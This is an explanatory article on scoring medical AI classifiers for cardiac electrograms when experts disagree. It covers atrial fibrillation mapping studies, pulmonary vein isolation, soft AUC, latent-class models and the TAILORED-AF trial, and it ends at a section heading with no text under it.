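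The data came from 35 patients whose persistent fibrillation had stopped during ablation. A basket-shaped catheter with 64 electrodes gave an eight-by-eight map of each atrium. The researchers cut the maps into 25 overlapping four-by-four grids every 5 milliseconds for one second, producing 5,000 grids per patient and 175,000 in total. Experts labelled each grid as showing rotation or not. Three readers independently labelled a random 1,050 of the grids, with 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.79. Agreement this high is unusual for a mapping task, perhaps because the processing had already turned messy signals into a picture with one pattern to look for.

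The researchers trained the network on 20 patients, tuned it on five and tested it on the other ten, where its accuracy was 95.0%. They published a confidence interval of 94.8% to 95.2%, which is far too narrow because they treated 50,000 overlapping grids as independent. The network averaged 251 errors per patient, with a standard deviation of 173, so an interval based on the ten patients is about 92.5% to 97.5%.

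The network's accuracy was 97.3% on grids where the three readers were unanimous and 85.1% where only two of them agreed. On a two-to-one split, readers match the majority two-thirds of the time on average, so the network matched the majority more often than the average reader did. However, the 1,050 grids came from all 35 patients, and it's unclear from the paper whether these two figures exclude the patients used for training.

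Software filtered the electrograms, rebuilt them from smooth waves and calculated the phase before the readers or the network classified the data. If this processing created a false rotation, both would probably make the same error. The parts of a grid that most influenced the network closely matched the places where experts had marked rotation (AUC 0.96). The network had evidently learned to use the same regions as the experts, but it would have done so even if some of the rotations were artefacts.

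### Later work on fibrillation maps

Experts agree less when they read the electrograms themselves. In *Deep Learning Classification of Unipolar Electrograms in Human Atrial Fibrillation*, Liao, Ragot and colleagues (2021) trained a network to find focal sources, small areas from which waves spread outwards. An electrode at such a source should record a purely downward deflection on each beat, because the wave moves away from it. Two cardiologists had labelled the signals by consensus during procedures on 78 patients. When two cardiologists later reread 50 random signals without seeing those labels, their kappa was 0.46 with each other and 0.43 with their own earlier readings. The network's AUC was 0.927 on all 50 signals and 0.980 on the 35 where the two rereadings agreed.

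The cardiologists also reread 50 of the network's worst apparent errors, where its score was furthest from the original label. Their kappa with each other was −0.02, no better than chance, so many of these apparent errors involved signals that the experts couldn't label consistently. These signals are not typical, though, because choosing the cases where a model and its labels differ most also tends to select wrong labels. After the cardiologists reviewed their disagreements and retrained, their agreement with their own readings rose to 0.71 on these difficult signals, so unclear rules probably caused part of the problem.

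Software can produce perfectly repeatable labels. Peiro-Corbacho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations of Intracardiac Electrograms for Atrial Fibrillation Driver Detection*, used computer-generated labels for recordings from 291 patients. Their models had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76 for focal and rotating activity labelled by a commercial module. The AUC was 0.93 for "entanglement", a mechanism the researchers had proposed themselves and labelled with software that included their own program. The higher AUC shows that a model can reproduce that labelling rule from the same electrograms, but not that entanglement sustains fibrillation.

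A better check is optical mapping, in which researchers stain heart muscle with a voltage-sensitive dye and film the electrical wave. Zolotarev, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Optical Mapping-Validated Machine Learning Improves Atrial Fibrillation Driver Detection by Multi-Electrode Mapping*, used a near-infrared version to label electrode recordings for a classifier. According to Skoltech's *Machine learning helps pinpoint sources of the most common cardiac arrhythmia*, electrode maps weren't accurate enough to provide the true locations needed for training. Peiro-Corbacho and colleagues give the classifier's F1 as 81%, from recordings of 11 human hearts. That score isn't directly comparable with the 95% accuracy of the 2020 network, but it measures agreement with the optical recordings, so a classifier misled by a false pattern in the electrode signals would score lower.

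In *Deep-learning-based electrode action potential mapping (DEAP Mapping) from annotation-free unipolar electrogram*, Seno, Kojima and colleagues (2024) placed transparent electrodes on six pig hearts so they could film the tissue and record from it at the same time. Of 55 recordings, 34 were usable. Their network's maps of disturbed conduction closely resembled those from the camera, with a similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical). The researchers also applied the network to two patients, and it showed delays and blocks that existing clinical systems had not shown. Without optical recordings from the patients, there was no way to tell whether these were real or false alarms.

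### Pulmonary vein isolation

To isolate a pulmonary vein, a cardiologist destroys a ring of tissue around its opening so that electrical signals can't cross. Whether signals still cross has a definite answer, which the cardiologist can find by pacing on one side of the ring and watching for a response on the other. It is harder to tell from electrograms alone, because an electrode inside the vein also picks up "far-field" signals from neighbouring parts of the heart.

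Researchers can test whether a pulmonary vein is isolated, so they can measure how often experts are wrong. *Validation of a machine learning algorithm to identify pulmonary vein isolation* (De Pooter, Timmers and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that used veins known to be isolated because their muscle was firing on its own without the beats reaching the atrium. Six experienced electrophysiologists classified vein status correctly 78% of the time, while an algorithm called PVI Analyzer was 93% accurate in its initial validation. Scoring a 93% accurate program against labels that were only 78% accurate would give a measured accuracy of about 74% if the errors were independent.

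De Pooter and colleagues then tested PVI Analyzer in ordinary practice. Their study, PVISION, enrolled 89 patients at four centres in France and Belgium and analysed 498 ten-second recordings, 248 made before ablation and 250 after. The cardiologist performing the procedure decided whether each vein was isolated without seeing the algorithm's answer. To confirm isolation, the cardiologist had to find that the vein's signals had disappeared, that its spontaneous beats no longer reached the atrium, or that pacing showed a block. The algorithm correctly identified 86% of the isolated veins and 87% of the others, with an AUC of 0.92.

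The labels from before ablation are close to certain. None of the patients had had a previous ablation, so all their veins should still have been connected. The 33 veins that the algorithm classified as isolated were therefore almost certainly misclassified. The researchers attributed 27 of these errors to a catheter that sat too deep in the vein to pick up its signals clearly. This happens more easily in procedures that use a freezing balloon, because the mapping catheter also has to support the balloon. Specificity was 79% in those procedures and 94% in procedures that used heat.

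The labels for recordings made after ablation are less certain. One of the three criteria, the disappearance of the vein's signals, is judged by eye from the same electrograms that the algorithm analysed, and the paper doesn't give the number of veins confirmed by each criterion. The researchers also excluded 41 recordings because the cardiologist couldn't confirm isolation by any of the criteria. If all 41 veins were in fact isolated, the algorithm's sensitivity on the full set could be from 74% to 88%. De Pooter and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool may be most useful when the cardiologist is unsure, but their test excluded those cases.

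PVISION also shows how much a score can depend on the signal when the labels stay the same. The researchers had 312 recordings from both a conventional system and a newer one from CathVision, the algorithm's developer. Sensitivity was 69% with the conventional system and 84% with the newer one, while specificity rose from 80% to 86%. A hospital with older equipment might therefore get worse results than the headline figures.

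Pacing can also expose mistakes that experts share. In *Comparison of Pentaspline Pulsed Field Ablation Catheter Mapping Modes* (2026), pacing confirmed that all 61 veins in 15 patients were isolated. Two observers then judged the veins from voltage maps, and a third settled their disagreements. Only 32 veins (52%) looked isolated on maps that compared electrodes on neighbouring arms of the catheter, versus 59 (97%) on maps that compared electrodes on the same arm. Most of the variation in the judgments came from the type of map, and very little from the observers. If the neighbouring-arm maps had supplied the reference standard, a classifier that was right about every vein would have been marked wrong on 29 of them, and measuring agreement between the observers would not have revealed the problem.

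Researchers can sometimes check individual signals by watching them change during treatment. In *A single-beat algorithm to discriminate farfield from nearfield bipolar voltage electrograms*, Schlageter, Badertscher and colleagues (2023) labelled 335 signals as coming from the vein or from elsewhere while a freezing balloon was isolating the vein. As the tissue freezes, activation reaches the vein later, so the vein's own signal can separate from the others. An algorithm matched these labels 82.7% of the time, about as often as specialists did.

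### Abnormal signals in the ventricles

After a heart attack, scar tissue in a ventricle can support ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Cardiologists look for late or jagged electrical signals that may mark the slow pathways responsible. For *The ARGO dataset* (2026), Orrù, Baldazzi and colleagues had three electrophysiologists independently label 1,962 electrograms from nine patients as normal, abnormal or unknown. There are no universally accepted criteria for an abnormal signal, so the annotators relied on published descriptions and their own judgment.

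Fleiss' kappa between annotators was 0.61. Each annotator also labelled 209 of the signals three times, and the kappa for agreement among an annotator's own labels ranged from 0.75 to 0.79. A good part of the disagreement between annotators may therefore come from individual inconsistency, which repeated readings could reduce.

The three annotators then met to agree unanimously on a final label for every signal. An engineer with no clinical authority over them moderated the meetings, and the software hid who had given each original label. The meetings took about 26 hours over 13 days. Two annotators' original labels matched the final ones fairly well (kappa 0.76 and 0.78), but the third's matched less well (0.58). That annotator may have made more mistakes or may just have been less persuasive, and the researchers accept that assertive members could have influenced the result.

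The final labels include 246 signals that the group couldn't classify, and 163 of these came from a single patient. An evaluator who drops the unclassified signals will lose about a fifth of that patient's data. The timing labels are also uncertain. The annotators marked where each abnormal signal began and ended, and the difference between their median start time and the agreed one had a standard deviation of 18 milliseconds. The abnormal signals had a median length of only 61 milliseconds.

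The ARGO labels describe the shape of a signal, and the researchers warn that an abnormal signal isn't necessarily a target for ablation. A cardiologist can test whether a site belongs to the circuit by entrainment, which means pacing slightly faster than the tachycardia and watching how the rhythm responds. *AI in the EP lab* (Anand and Rajawat, 2026) notes that software can highlight a likely pathway, but cardiologists still need entrainment to distinguish it from a dead end. Many patients can't tolerate the fast rhythm for long, so cardiologists can't test every site this way.

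Without such a test, experts can differ widely about where the target is. In *Interobserver variability in target definition for stereotactic arrhythmia radioablation* (2023), ten electrophysiologists outlined structures for a treatment that uses radiation instead of a catheter. Their outlines of the spinal canal overlapped almost perfectly, with an average Dice score of 0.97. When they outlined the source of the tachycardia from case descriptions, the average was 0.40. The same people used the same software for both tasks, so poor drawing can't explain the difference.

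### What a physical check changes

The table compares the mapping tasks by whether anything other than expert opinion can test the label.

| Task | Usual source of labels | Physical check | Where it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractionated or dispersed electrograms** | Experts or software rules | None for the label itself | Nowhere |
| **Rotating waves in fibrillation** | Experts reading processed maps | Optical mapping | Hearts removed from the body |
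| **Abnormal ventricular signals** | Experts | Entrainment, which tests the site and not the signal's shape | Patients who can tolerate the tachycardia |
| **Pulmonary vein isolation** | The cardiologist performing the procedure | Pacing, or spontaneous beats that stay in the vein | Many ordinary procedures |

When the labels come from a physical check, a score of 87% estimates how often the software is right about the heart. The 95% accuracy for rotating waves instead estimates how often the network would agree with the experts on similar maps. That figure could be close to how often the network is right about the tissue, but the study provides no way to determine how close.

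Even a good physical check confirms only a narrow fact. Pacing shows that a vein is isolated during the test, but De Pooter and colleagues cite studies in which only about 85% of veins were still isolated after 180 days. A camera can show where a wave rotates, but not whether destroying that tissue would end the fibrillation.

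## How can a model be scored when experts give no single answer?

An evaluator can score a model without first reducing the experts' answers to one label per case. This is most useful for classes such as dispersion, where no physical test can settle a disagreement. The table lists four methods.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare the model with each expert** | Several labels per case | Whether the model differs from the experts more than they differ from one another |
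| **Use soft labels** | The share of positive votes for each case | An AUC that reflects how divided the experts were |
| **Estimate the hidden true class** | Usually three or more labels per case, and who gave them | A probability for each case and error rates for each expert |
| **Vary the reference label** | Several labels per case | An average score and a range |

All four rely only on the experts' answers, so none of them can reveal a mistake that every expert makes.

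### Comparing the model with each expert

Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, a paper from the 2020 ICLR machine-learning conference, compare a model's disagreement with the experts to the experts' disagreement with one another. In its simplest form,

discrepancy ratio = average disagreement between the model and an expert / average disagreement between two experts

A ratio below 1 means the model differs from the experts less than they differ from one another. Suppose three experts label 100 cases, agree on 70 and split two to one on 30. In each split, two of the three pairs of experts disagree, so each pair disagrees on 20 cases on average. A model that always gives the majority label disagrees with one expert in each split, so it disagrees with each expert on 10 cases on average. Its ratio is 0.5, the lowest possible with three experts.

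A second model also matches the majority whenever the experts split, but it disagrees with all three on 10 of the 70 cases where they agreed. In total, it disagrees with an average expert on 20 cases, so its ratio is 1 and it looks like a typical expert. Predicting the majority on disputed cases can therefore offset mistakes on clear ones when the ratio is calculated.

Daks and colleagues tested the ratio on two medical imaging tasks and report that their models outperformed the best experts in the data. A low ratio alone can't show that a model is better than the experts. If three independent experts are each 85% accurate, a perfect model has a ratio of 0.15/0.255 = 0.59, but a model that copies their majority vote, including its mistakes, has a lower ratio of 0.5.

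Ratios from different papers may not be comparable. *Learn2Agree* (2021) divides the model's kappa with the experts by the experts' kappa with one another, so a value above 1 favours the model. It first converts each kappa with a function that squeezes the values together. If the model's kappa with each expert is 0.8 and the experts' kappa with one another is 0.4, the ratio is only 1.15, rather than 2. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) uses positive predictive value and sensitivity instead of kappa. Its experts differed so much that a score could change severalfold depending on which expert was the reference standard.

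A ratio also doesn't show whether chance could explain the result. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test for researchers who want to replace human annotators with a language model, but the same steps work for any model that assigns labels. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases.

The evaluator leaves out one annotator and checks, for each case, whether the model or that annotator agrees with more of the others. Suppose three of the four remaining experts call an electrogram dispersed. If the model does too and the omitted expert doesn't, the model wins that case. If both give the same answer, they tie. The evaluator then tests whether the model does well enough against the omitted annotator, with a small allowance in the model's favor because human labels cost more. This is repeated for every annotator,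 and the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for multiple tests.

This procedure requires a record of who gave each label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different experts label different cases, as in the EEG study by Jing and colleagues. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and a panel of at least three human labels for each. It measures agreement within the panels, replaces one label per case with the model's, and measures agreement again. The model passes if agreement falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

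For a panel of the standard size, the default margin is 10% of the experts' disagreement. If their agreement is 0.60, replacing an expert with the model may lower it by up to 0.04, to 0.56. Omar and colleagues tried the test with 18 language models on 20 data sets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. About 100 cases were often enough for the test.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement between experts is at least 0.2, because below that the experts share too little judgment for a model to preserve. The residents who looked for blocked coronary arteries on ECGs wouldn't qualify, because their kappa was 0.09. The test can also mislead when experts agree perfectly. If they were all wrong about the same 10% of cases, the margin would be zero and a model that got every case right would fail.

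Comparisons with individual experts also need complete records. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 public cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the images good enough to judge in 318 cases, but the researchers could reconstruct each dermatologist's list of diagnoses for only 78 of them. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 than about the other 240, so the comparison covered unusually difficult cases.

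### Scoring against soft labels

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, use soft labels directly in the AUC. A case with a share *p* of positive votes counts as *p* of a positive and 1 − *p* of a negative. The evaluator takes every pair of cases, multiplies the positive part of the case that the model scored higher by the negative part of the other, and adds up the results:

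soft AUC = sum of *p*(higher) × [1 − *p*(lower)] / [total of *p* × total of (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a model ranks four cases in the order of the share of experts who called each one positive: 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The positive shares add up to 2, and so do the negative shares, so the denominator is 2 × 2 = 4. The six pairs contribute 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 0.36, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 3.36, so the soft AUC is 0.84. A majority vote would turn the same shares into two positives and two negatives, and the model would have an AUC of 1.

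No model could score above 0.84 on these cases, partly because any ranking contradicts some of the votes. Some experts called the third case positive and some called the second negative. That combination adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the denominator and nothing to the sum, which lowers the maximum score by 0.04. The other 0.12 is lost as a side effect of the formula, which treats each disputed case as part positive and part negative. The denominator therefore includes comparisons of each disputed case with itself, which no ranking can get right.

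Lionetti and colleagues also give a faster version of the formula that counts these self-comparisons as correct, which would make the score 0.96. The two versions are equal only when every label is 0 or 1, though the paper presents them as equal. The faster version raises every model's score by the same amount, so the choice doesn't affect comparisons between models. With hundreds of cases, the increase is very small. In either version, readers should compare a soft AUC with the highest possible score for that data set, which an evaluator can find by ranking the cases by their soft labels.

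The next table shows how two small changes in the ranking affect each measure.

| Expert shares, in the order the model ranks the cases | Majority-vote AUC | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0** | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| **0.6, 1.0, 0.4, 0** | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| **1.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0** | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Swapping two neighbouring cases changes the soft AUC in proportion to the difference between their shares. The majority-vote AUC does not change with the swap in the second row, where the model put a disputed case above a unanimous one. It falls sharply with the swap in the third row, where the experts were almost as divided about one case as about the other. The second row's ranking therefore has the higher majority-vote AUC, while the third row's has the higher soft AUC.

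Lionetti and colleagues found similar reversals in real data when they tested four standard image-recognition networks on skin photographs and chest X-rays. The table shows the results for enlarged hearts in 500 X-rays that eight radiologists had labelled.

| Network | Majority-vote AUC | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **EfficientNet-b0** | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| **ResNet-50** | 0.732 | 0.678 |
| **VGG-16** | 0.717 | 0.694 |
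| **ViT-base** | 0.632 | 0.616 |

VGG-16 moved from third place to first, but chance could easily explain the new order, because the top three soft AUCs are within 0.016 of one another and only 126 of the X-rays were positive by majority vote. The researchers also rescored ten models from a public leaderboard for chest X-rays, and the leader changed for two of five findings. The model that had ranked first for enlarged hearts dropped to sixth, although its soft AUC was only 0.004 below the new leader's.

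To test how stable the rankings were, Lionetti and colleagues resampled the experts' votes 1,000 times and ranked the models again each time. In the paper's first version, the average rank correlation with the original order across 13 tasks was 0.50 for the ordinary AUC and 0.60 for the soft AUC. They later tested nine tasks separately and found that the soft AUC's rankings were significantly more stable in only three. For average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, the gain was significant in eight of the nine.

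Soft labels from small panels are imprecise, and a single AUC, whether soft or ordinary, doesn't show which cases a model gets wrong. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) examines software that judges whether a surgeon has the "critical view of safety", the view of the anatomy needed before cutting during gallbladder removal. The researchers fitted a statistical model to experts' votes and held the overall rate of false confirmations at 10%. As the AUC rose from 0.62, the predicted rate fell towards 2% on clear cases but rose from 13% towards 30% on disputed ones. Across eleven scoring methods tested on real data, a higher AUC also tended to go with more false confirmations on disputed cases. The rank correlation was 0.89, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.92.

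Volta could calculate a soft AUC from its existing test with five expert readers, in which the software's output rose with the number of readers who saw dispersion.

### Estimating the hidden true class

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight, even if one is much more accurate than the others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true classes and each annotator's error rates together. Statisticians call this kind of method a latent-class model, because the true class is latent, or hidden. The calculation alternates between two estimates:

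1. Start with a guess about each case, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each expert's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Treat those rates as correct, and calculate the probability that each case is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the odds that a case is positive start at prevalence / (1 − prevalence). Each positive call multiplies the odds by the expert's sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each negative call multiplies them by the expert's (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. A positive call from an expert who rarely raises false alarms therefore has a strong influence on the odds.

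Suppose experts A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate on both positive and negative cases, their errors are independent, and half of 1,000 cases are positive.

| Votes | Cases | Cases in which the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| **All three agree** | 510 | 504 |
| **A disagrees with B and C** | 110 | 56 |
| **B disagrees with A and C** | 150 | 126 |
| **C disagrees with A and B** | 230 | 216 |

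The evaluator knows the votes but not how often the majority is right. Scored against the majority vote, A appears to be 89% accurate, B 85% and C 77%. One round of steps 3 and 2 lowers these estimates to 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds bring them to the true values. The method also shows that B and C are right in only 51% of the 110 cases where they outvote A, although a majority vote would treat those cases like any others. The evaluator can then use the estimated probabilities as soft labels for a classifier, or include the classifier as a fourth annotator and estimate its error rates directly.

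The method normally needs at least three annotators. When two experts' errors are independent, the share of cases that both call positive follows a standard formula, which *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) applies to pairs of diagnostic tests:

prevalence × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − prevalence)(1 − specificity₁)(1 − specificity₂)

Two experts can vote in four combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide three independent numbers. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and two rates for each expert. Three experts provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough for an estimate but leaves no spare data to test whether the errors are independent.

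The results can be badly wrong if experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose B trained C, and C makes exactly the same mistakes as B, so C is also 80% accurate. B and C agree on all 1,000 cases, and A differs from them on 260. The method estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and A is 74% accurate, so the best expert appears to be the worst. A perfect classifier scored against the estimated classes would appear to be 80% accurate, while one that copied B's mistakes would appear perfect. Real experts' errors rarely overlap this completely, but partial overlap usually biases the estimates in the same direction.

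Experts who share errors disagree less often than they would if their errors were independent. Two experts who err independently at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ should disagree on *e*₁(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₁) of yes-or-no cases, which is 26% for A and B. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) applied this check to ten experts who compared the structures of materials, and 44 of the 45 pairs disagreed less than predicted. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the experts shared a criterion, because cases that are hard for everyone have the same effect. They could estimate error rates because they had a computed score to stand in for the correct answers. An evaluator without such a score can't use error rates from a latent-class model, because that model already assumes that errors are independent.

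Experts and classifiers may also find the same cases hard. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, dermatologists looked at skin images that neural networks consistently misclassified. The dermatologists' kappa with the reference labels was 0.08 on these images, compared with 0.61 on a control set. Agreement among the dermatologists fell less, from 0.46 on the control set to 0.28 on the misclassified images, where they agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. A latent-class model based on their votes would probably overestimate their accuracy on such images.

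Some latent-class models allow for dependent errors. Olayinka warns, however, that how a model represents this dependence can substantially change the estimated sensitivity and specificity, and that wrong assumptions can make a test look more accurate than it is.

### Carrying uncertainty into the score

Stutz and colleagues score a classifier against many plausible sets of reference labels instead of one. To create each set, they use a statistical model based on the experts' answers to draw class probabilities for each case, then take the most probable class as the reference label. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the classifier's average score and how much it varied.

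A setting called reliability determines how far the draws can differ from the experts' votes. In a yes-or-no version of the simpler model, a 3–2 vote gives an average positive share of 0.6. With a reliability of 5, the share falls below 0.5 in 31% of draws, which reverses the label. A 4–1 vote is reversed in 6% of draws, and a unanimous vote is never reversed.

Suppose five experts are unanimous on 60 of 100 cases, split 4–1 on 20 and 3–2 on 20, and a classifier always matches the majority. Its ordinary accuracy is 100%, but its average accuracy over the draws is 92.5%, and about 95% of draws give a score between 88% and 97%. If the evaluator trusts the experts more and sets the reliability to 20, the average rises to 96.4%. The votes don't determine which setting is right, so Stutz and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of settings.

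The method was applied to photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses. Each dermatologist gave a list of likely conditions, often ranked. The conventional approach gives a condition a weight of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, adds up the weights across dermatologists and treats the condition with the highest total as correct.

In one case, six dermatologists were split mainly between haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Two classifiers each suggested three conditions. The first included haemangioma but not melanoma, and the second included both. Both classifiers would be right if haemangioma were the reference label. Over the draws, the second classifier included the most probable condition at least 99% of the time. The first did so 70% of the time under one statistical model and 52% under another,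 so the result depends on the statistical model as well as the reliability setting.

The reference label was considerably uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases in the data set. An answer counted as correct if one of the classifier's three suggestions was the reference condition. By this measure, one classifier's accuracy at a medium reliability varied by up to four percentage points between the best and worst draws. Conventional scoring usually gave higher accuracy than the average over the draws. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers required a classifier's top two or three conditions to match the experts' top two or three, and this stricter rule also changed the ranking of the four classifiers they tested.

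The draws mainly represent uncertainty about what the experts collectively think. If 55% of all dermatologists favoured haemangioma, a large enough panel would make it the reference label in nearly every draw, although the diagnosis would still be disputed. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, which adding more experts wouldn't fix.

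### More cases or more annotators per case

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels might get one label for each of 1,000 cases or five labels for each of 200. Labeling more cases gives a more precise estimate of how often a model agrees with a randomly chosen expert. For example, if the model agrees with such an expert 98% of the time on 60% of cases and 60% of the time on the rest, its average agreement is 83%. The standard error of the estimate is 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.7 points with 200. But single labels don't show how much experts disagree, and none of the methods above can be used with only one label per case.

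Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this trade-off with simulations based on online texts that people had rated for offensiveness or toxicity. The two main data sets had five ratings per text. One simulated model gave ratings with the same distribution as the human ones, and the other gave slightly distorted ratings. The researchers calculated how many texts and ratings per text they would need to detect the difference between the two models.

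The best balance between the number of texts and the number of ratings per text depended on the metric. When the metric was the average gap between a model's mean rating and the human mean, adding ratings per text helped more than adding texts. With 1,000 texts, this metric required at least 25 ratings per text, or 25,000 in total. When the metric was the number of texts on which each model came closer to the human mean, adding texts helped more, because a slight change in the mean human rating usually doesn't change which model is closer.

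Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that, in a follow-up study, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the balance between the number of cases and the number of raters per case suited the metric. According to the technology news site The Decoder, many cases with a few raters each worked better for measuring accuracy against a majority vote, while fewer cases with many raters each worked better for measuring the full spread of opinion.

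These numbers don't apply directly to medical signals. People may reasonably differ about whether a post is offensive, and Homan and colleagues treat the spread of ratings as the truth to be predicted. But a piece of heart tissue either helps sustain fibrillation or doesn't. Developers are also unlikely to find 25 cardiologists to label every electrogram. Electrograms from the same patient resemble one another, so the number of patients matters as well as the number of segments.

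A developer can also combine the two designs by collecting one label per patient for many patients and several labels per patient for a smaller random sample. Volta's single-annotated and five-reader test sets resemble this. The larger set can give a more precise average, and the smaller one can show how much the experts disagree, if both represent the same kinds of patients and signals.

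## Can patient outcomes replace expert labels?

Patient outcomes can show whether treatment guided by a classifier works, but not which of the classifier's labels were right. A trial gives one result per patient, while the classifier may label signals from hundreds of sites in that patient's heart. A classifier may also help patients even if experts dispute the labels it was trained on, and perfect agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a benefit.

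Suppose a cardiologist can ablate any of 100 sites in a patient's atria, and four of them sustain the fibrillation. Two experts each mark 20 sites as dispersed. Their lists share only eight sites, including all four that sustain the fibrillation. The experts' kappa is 0.25, yet ablation guided by either list would destroy all four sites. A program that copied one expert would score badly against the other and still be useful. But if both experts and the program marked the same 20 sites, and none of these sustained the fibrillation, ablating them would not help the patient, despite the perfect agreement.

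### The TAILORED-AF trial

Volta funded TAILORED-AF, a randomised trial of ablation guided by its software. Deisenhofer and colleagues recruited patients whose fibrillation had lasted between three months and five years and had not responded to at least one drug. Fifty-one operators at 26 centres in Europe and the United States treated 370 patients. Every patient had pulmonary vein isolation. In 187 patients, cardiologists also ablated the areas that the software marked as dispersed, while the other 183 had vein isolation alone.

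Volta designed the trial with input from a steering committee, but an independent research company did the primary analysis. The patients and the specialists who reviewed their heart recordings didn't know which procedure each patient had received, though the operators necessarily did.

The main outcome was having no recorded episode of atrial fibrillation longer than 30 seconds between 3 and 12 months after a single procedure. Patients had a 24-hour recording at 3, 6 and 12 months, and the researchers asked them to send a 30-second recording from a portable monitor at least once a week. The rhythm results cover the 357 patients who were still in the trial after three months.

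| | AI-guided ablation plus vein isolation | Vein isolation alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Free from atrial fibrillation, one procedure** | 88% | 70% |
| **Free from any atrial arrhythmia, one procedure** | 60% | 60% |
| **Free from any atrial arrhythmia, one or two procedures** | 76% | 71% |
| **Average procedure time** | 178 minutes | 92 minutes |
| **Average time delivering ablation energy** | 42 minutes | 20 minutes |
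| **Share of the left atrium ablated** | 31% | 17% |
| **Deaths, strokes and other serious events counted for safety** | 8 of 187 | 5 of 183 |

The difference in atrial fibrillation is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). It was larger still in patients whose fibrillation had lasted at least six months (88% against 65%). The five-point difference in any arrhythmia after one or two procedures was not significant (p = 0.07).

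The first two rows of the table differ because about 28% of patients in the AI-guided group had no fibrillation but did have another atrial arrhythmia, compared with about 10% after vein isolation alone. Most of these arrhythmias were atrial tachycardias, which are fast, regular rhythms often caused by a single wave circling a fixed path. In the AI-guided group, 43 of the 50 repeat procedures were for tachycardias, whereas 29 of the 38 in the group that had vein isolation alone were for fibrillation.

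Deisenhofer and colleagues regard a tachycardia as a step towards a normal rhythm, because cardiologists understand it better than fibrillation and can ablate it more easily. All 43 repeat procedures for tachycardia stopped the arrhythmia. But a patient who needs a second procedure may not see the first as a success, and scars from the additional ablation may have created some of the new circuits.

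### What the trial compared

The two groups differed in more than the software's labels. In the AI-guided group, the protocol had operators connect ablated areas to one another if they were within two centimetres, or to an isolated vein or a valve. They tried to stop the fibrillation during the procedure, and if it turned into a tachycardia, they ablated that too. In the other group, the protocol forbade almost all ablation beyond the veins during the first procedure. The trial therefore compared two whole strategies, and operators destroyed nearly twice as much of the left atrium in the AI-guided group.

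Extra ablation might reduce fibrillation wherever the operator places it, because it leaves less healthy tissue for the waves to travel through. Deisenhofer and colleagues point out that most randomised trials of adding a fixed pattern of ablation to vein isolation have found no benefit. This is some evidence that location matters, but those trials had different patients and different amounts of ablation, so they can't replace the missing control group. Among the 150 patients with data, the software found dispersion in the roof of the left atrium in 94%, the back wall in 86% and the front wall in 84%, so a fixed pattern across those three regions would have overlapped with many of its targets.

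A trial would need other comparison groups to separate these explanations.

| Treatment in the comparison group | What a difference from AI-guided ablation would show | Included in TAILORED-AF |
|---|---|---|
| **Vein isolation alone** | Whether the whole strategy works better | Yes |
| **Vein isolation plus equal ablation away from the marked sites** | Whether the marked sites matter | No |
| **Vein isolation plus dispersion sites that cardiologists choose by eye** | Whether the software chooses better than experts | No |
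| **The same strategy with software trained on other experts' labels** | Whether one set of labels is more useful than another | No |

A commentary from the European Society of Cardiology also notes that no group received additional ablation without AI support. It warns of unnecessary tissue damage and criticises the trial paper for giving little detail on how the software limits false positives. The trial's main outcome is a poor test for false positives. If the software marks 20 sites and only four sustain the fibrillation, ablating all 20 will still stop it. The 16 unnecessary ablations will be reflected only in a longer procedure and more scar tissue.

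A cardiologist can see whether fibrillation stops while ablating a site, but this immediate result may not be a reliable label for that site. Fibrillation stopped during ablation in 66% of patients in the AI-guided group and 15% in the other group. Within the AI-guided group, however, patients whose fibrillation stopped were no more likely than the rest to be free from it a year later, although they were more likely to be free from all atrial arrhythmias. Fibrillation may also stop at a site because of all the ablation that came before, so ablating the last site isn't necessarily what stopped it.

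### The software against the human eye

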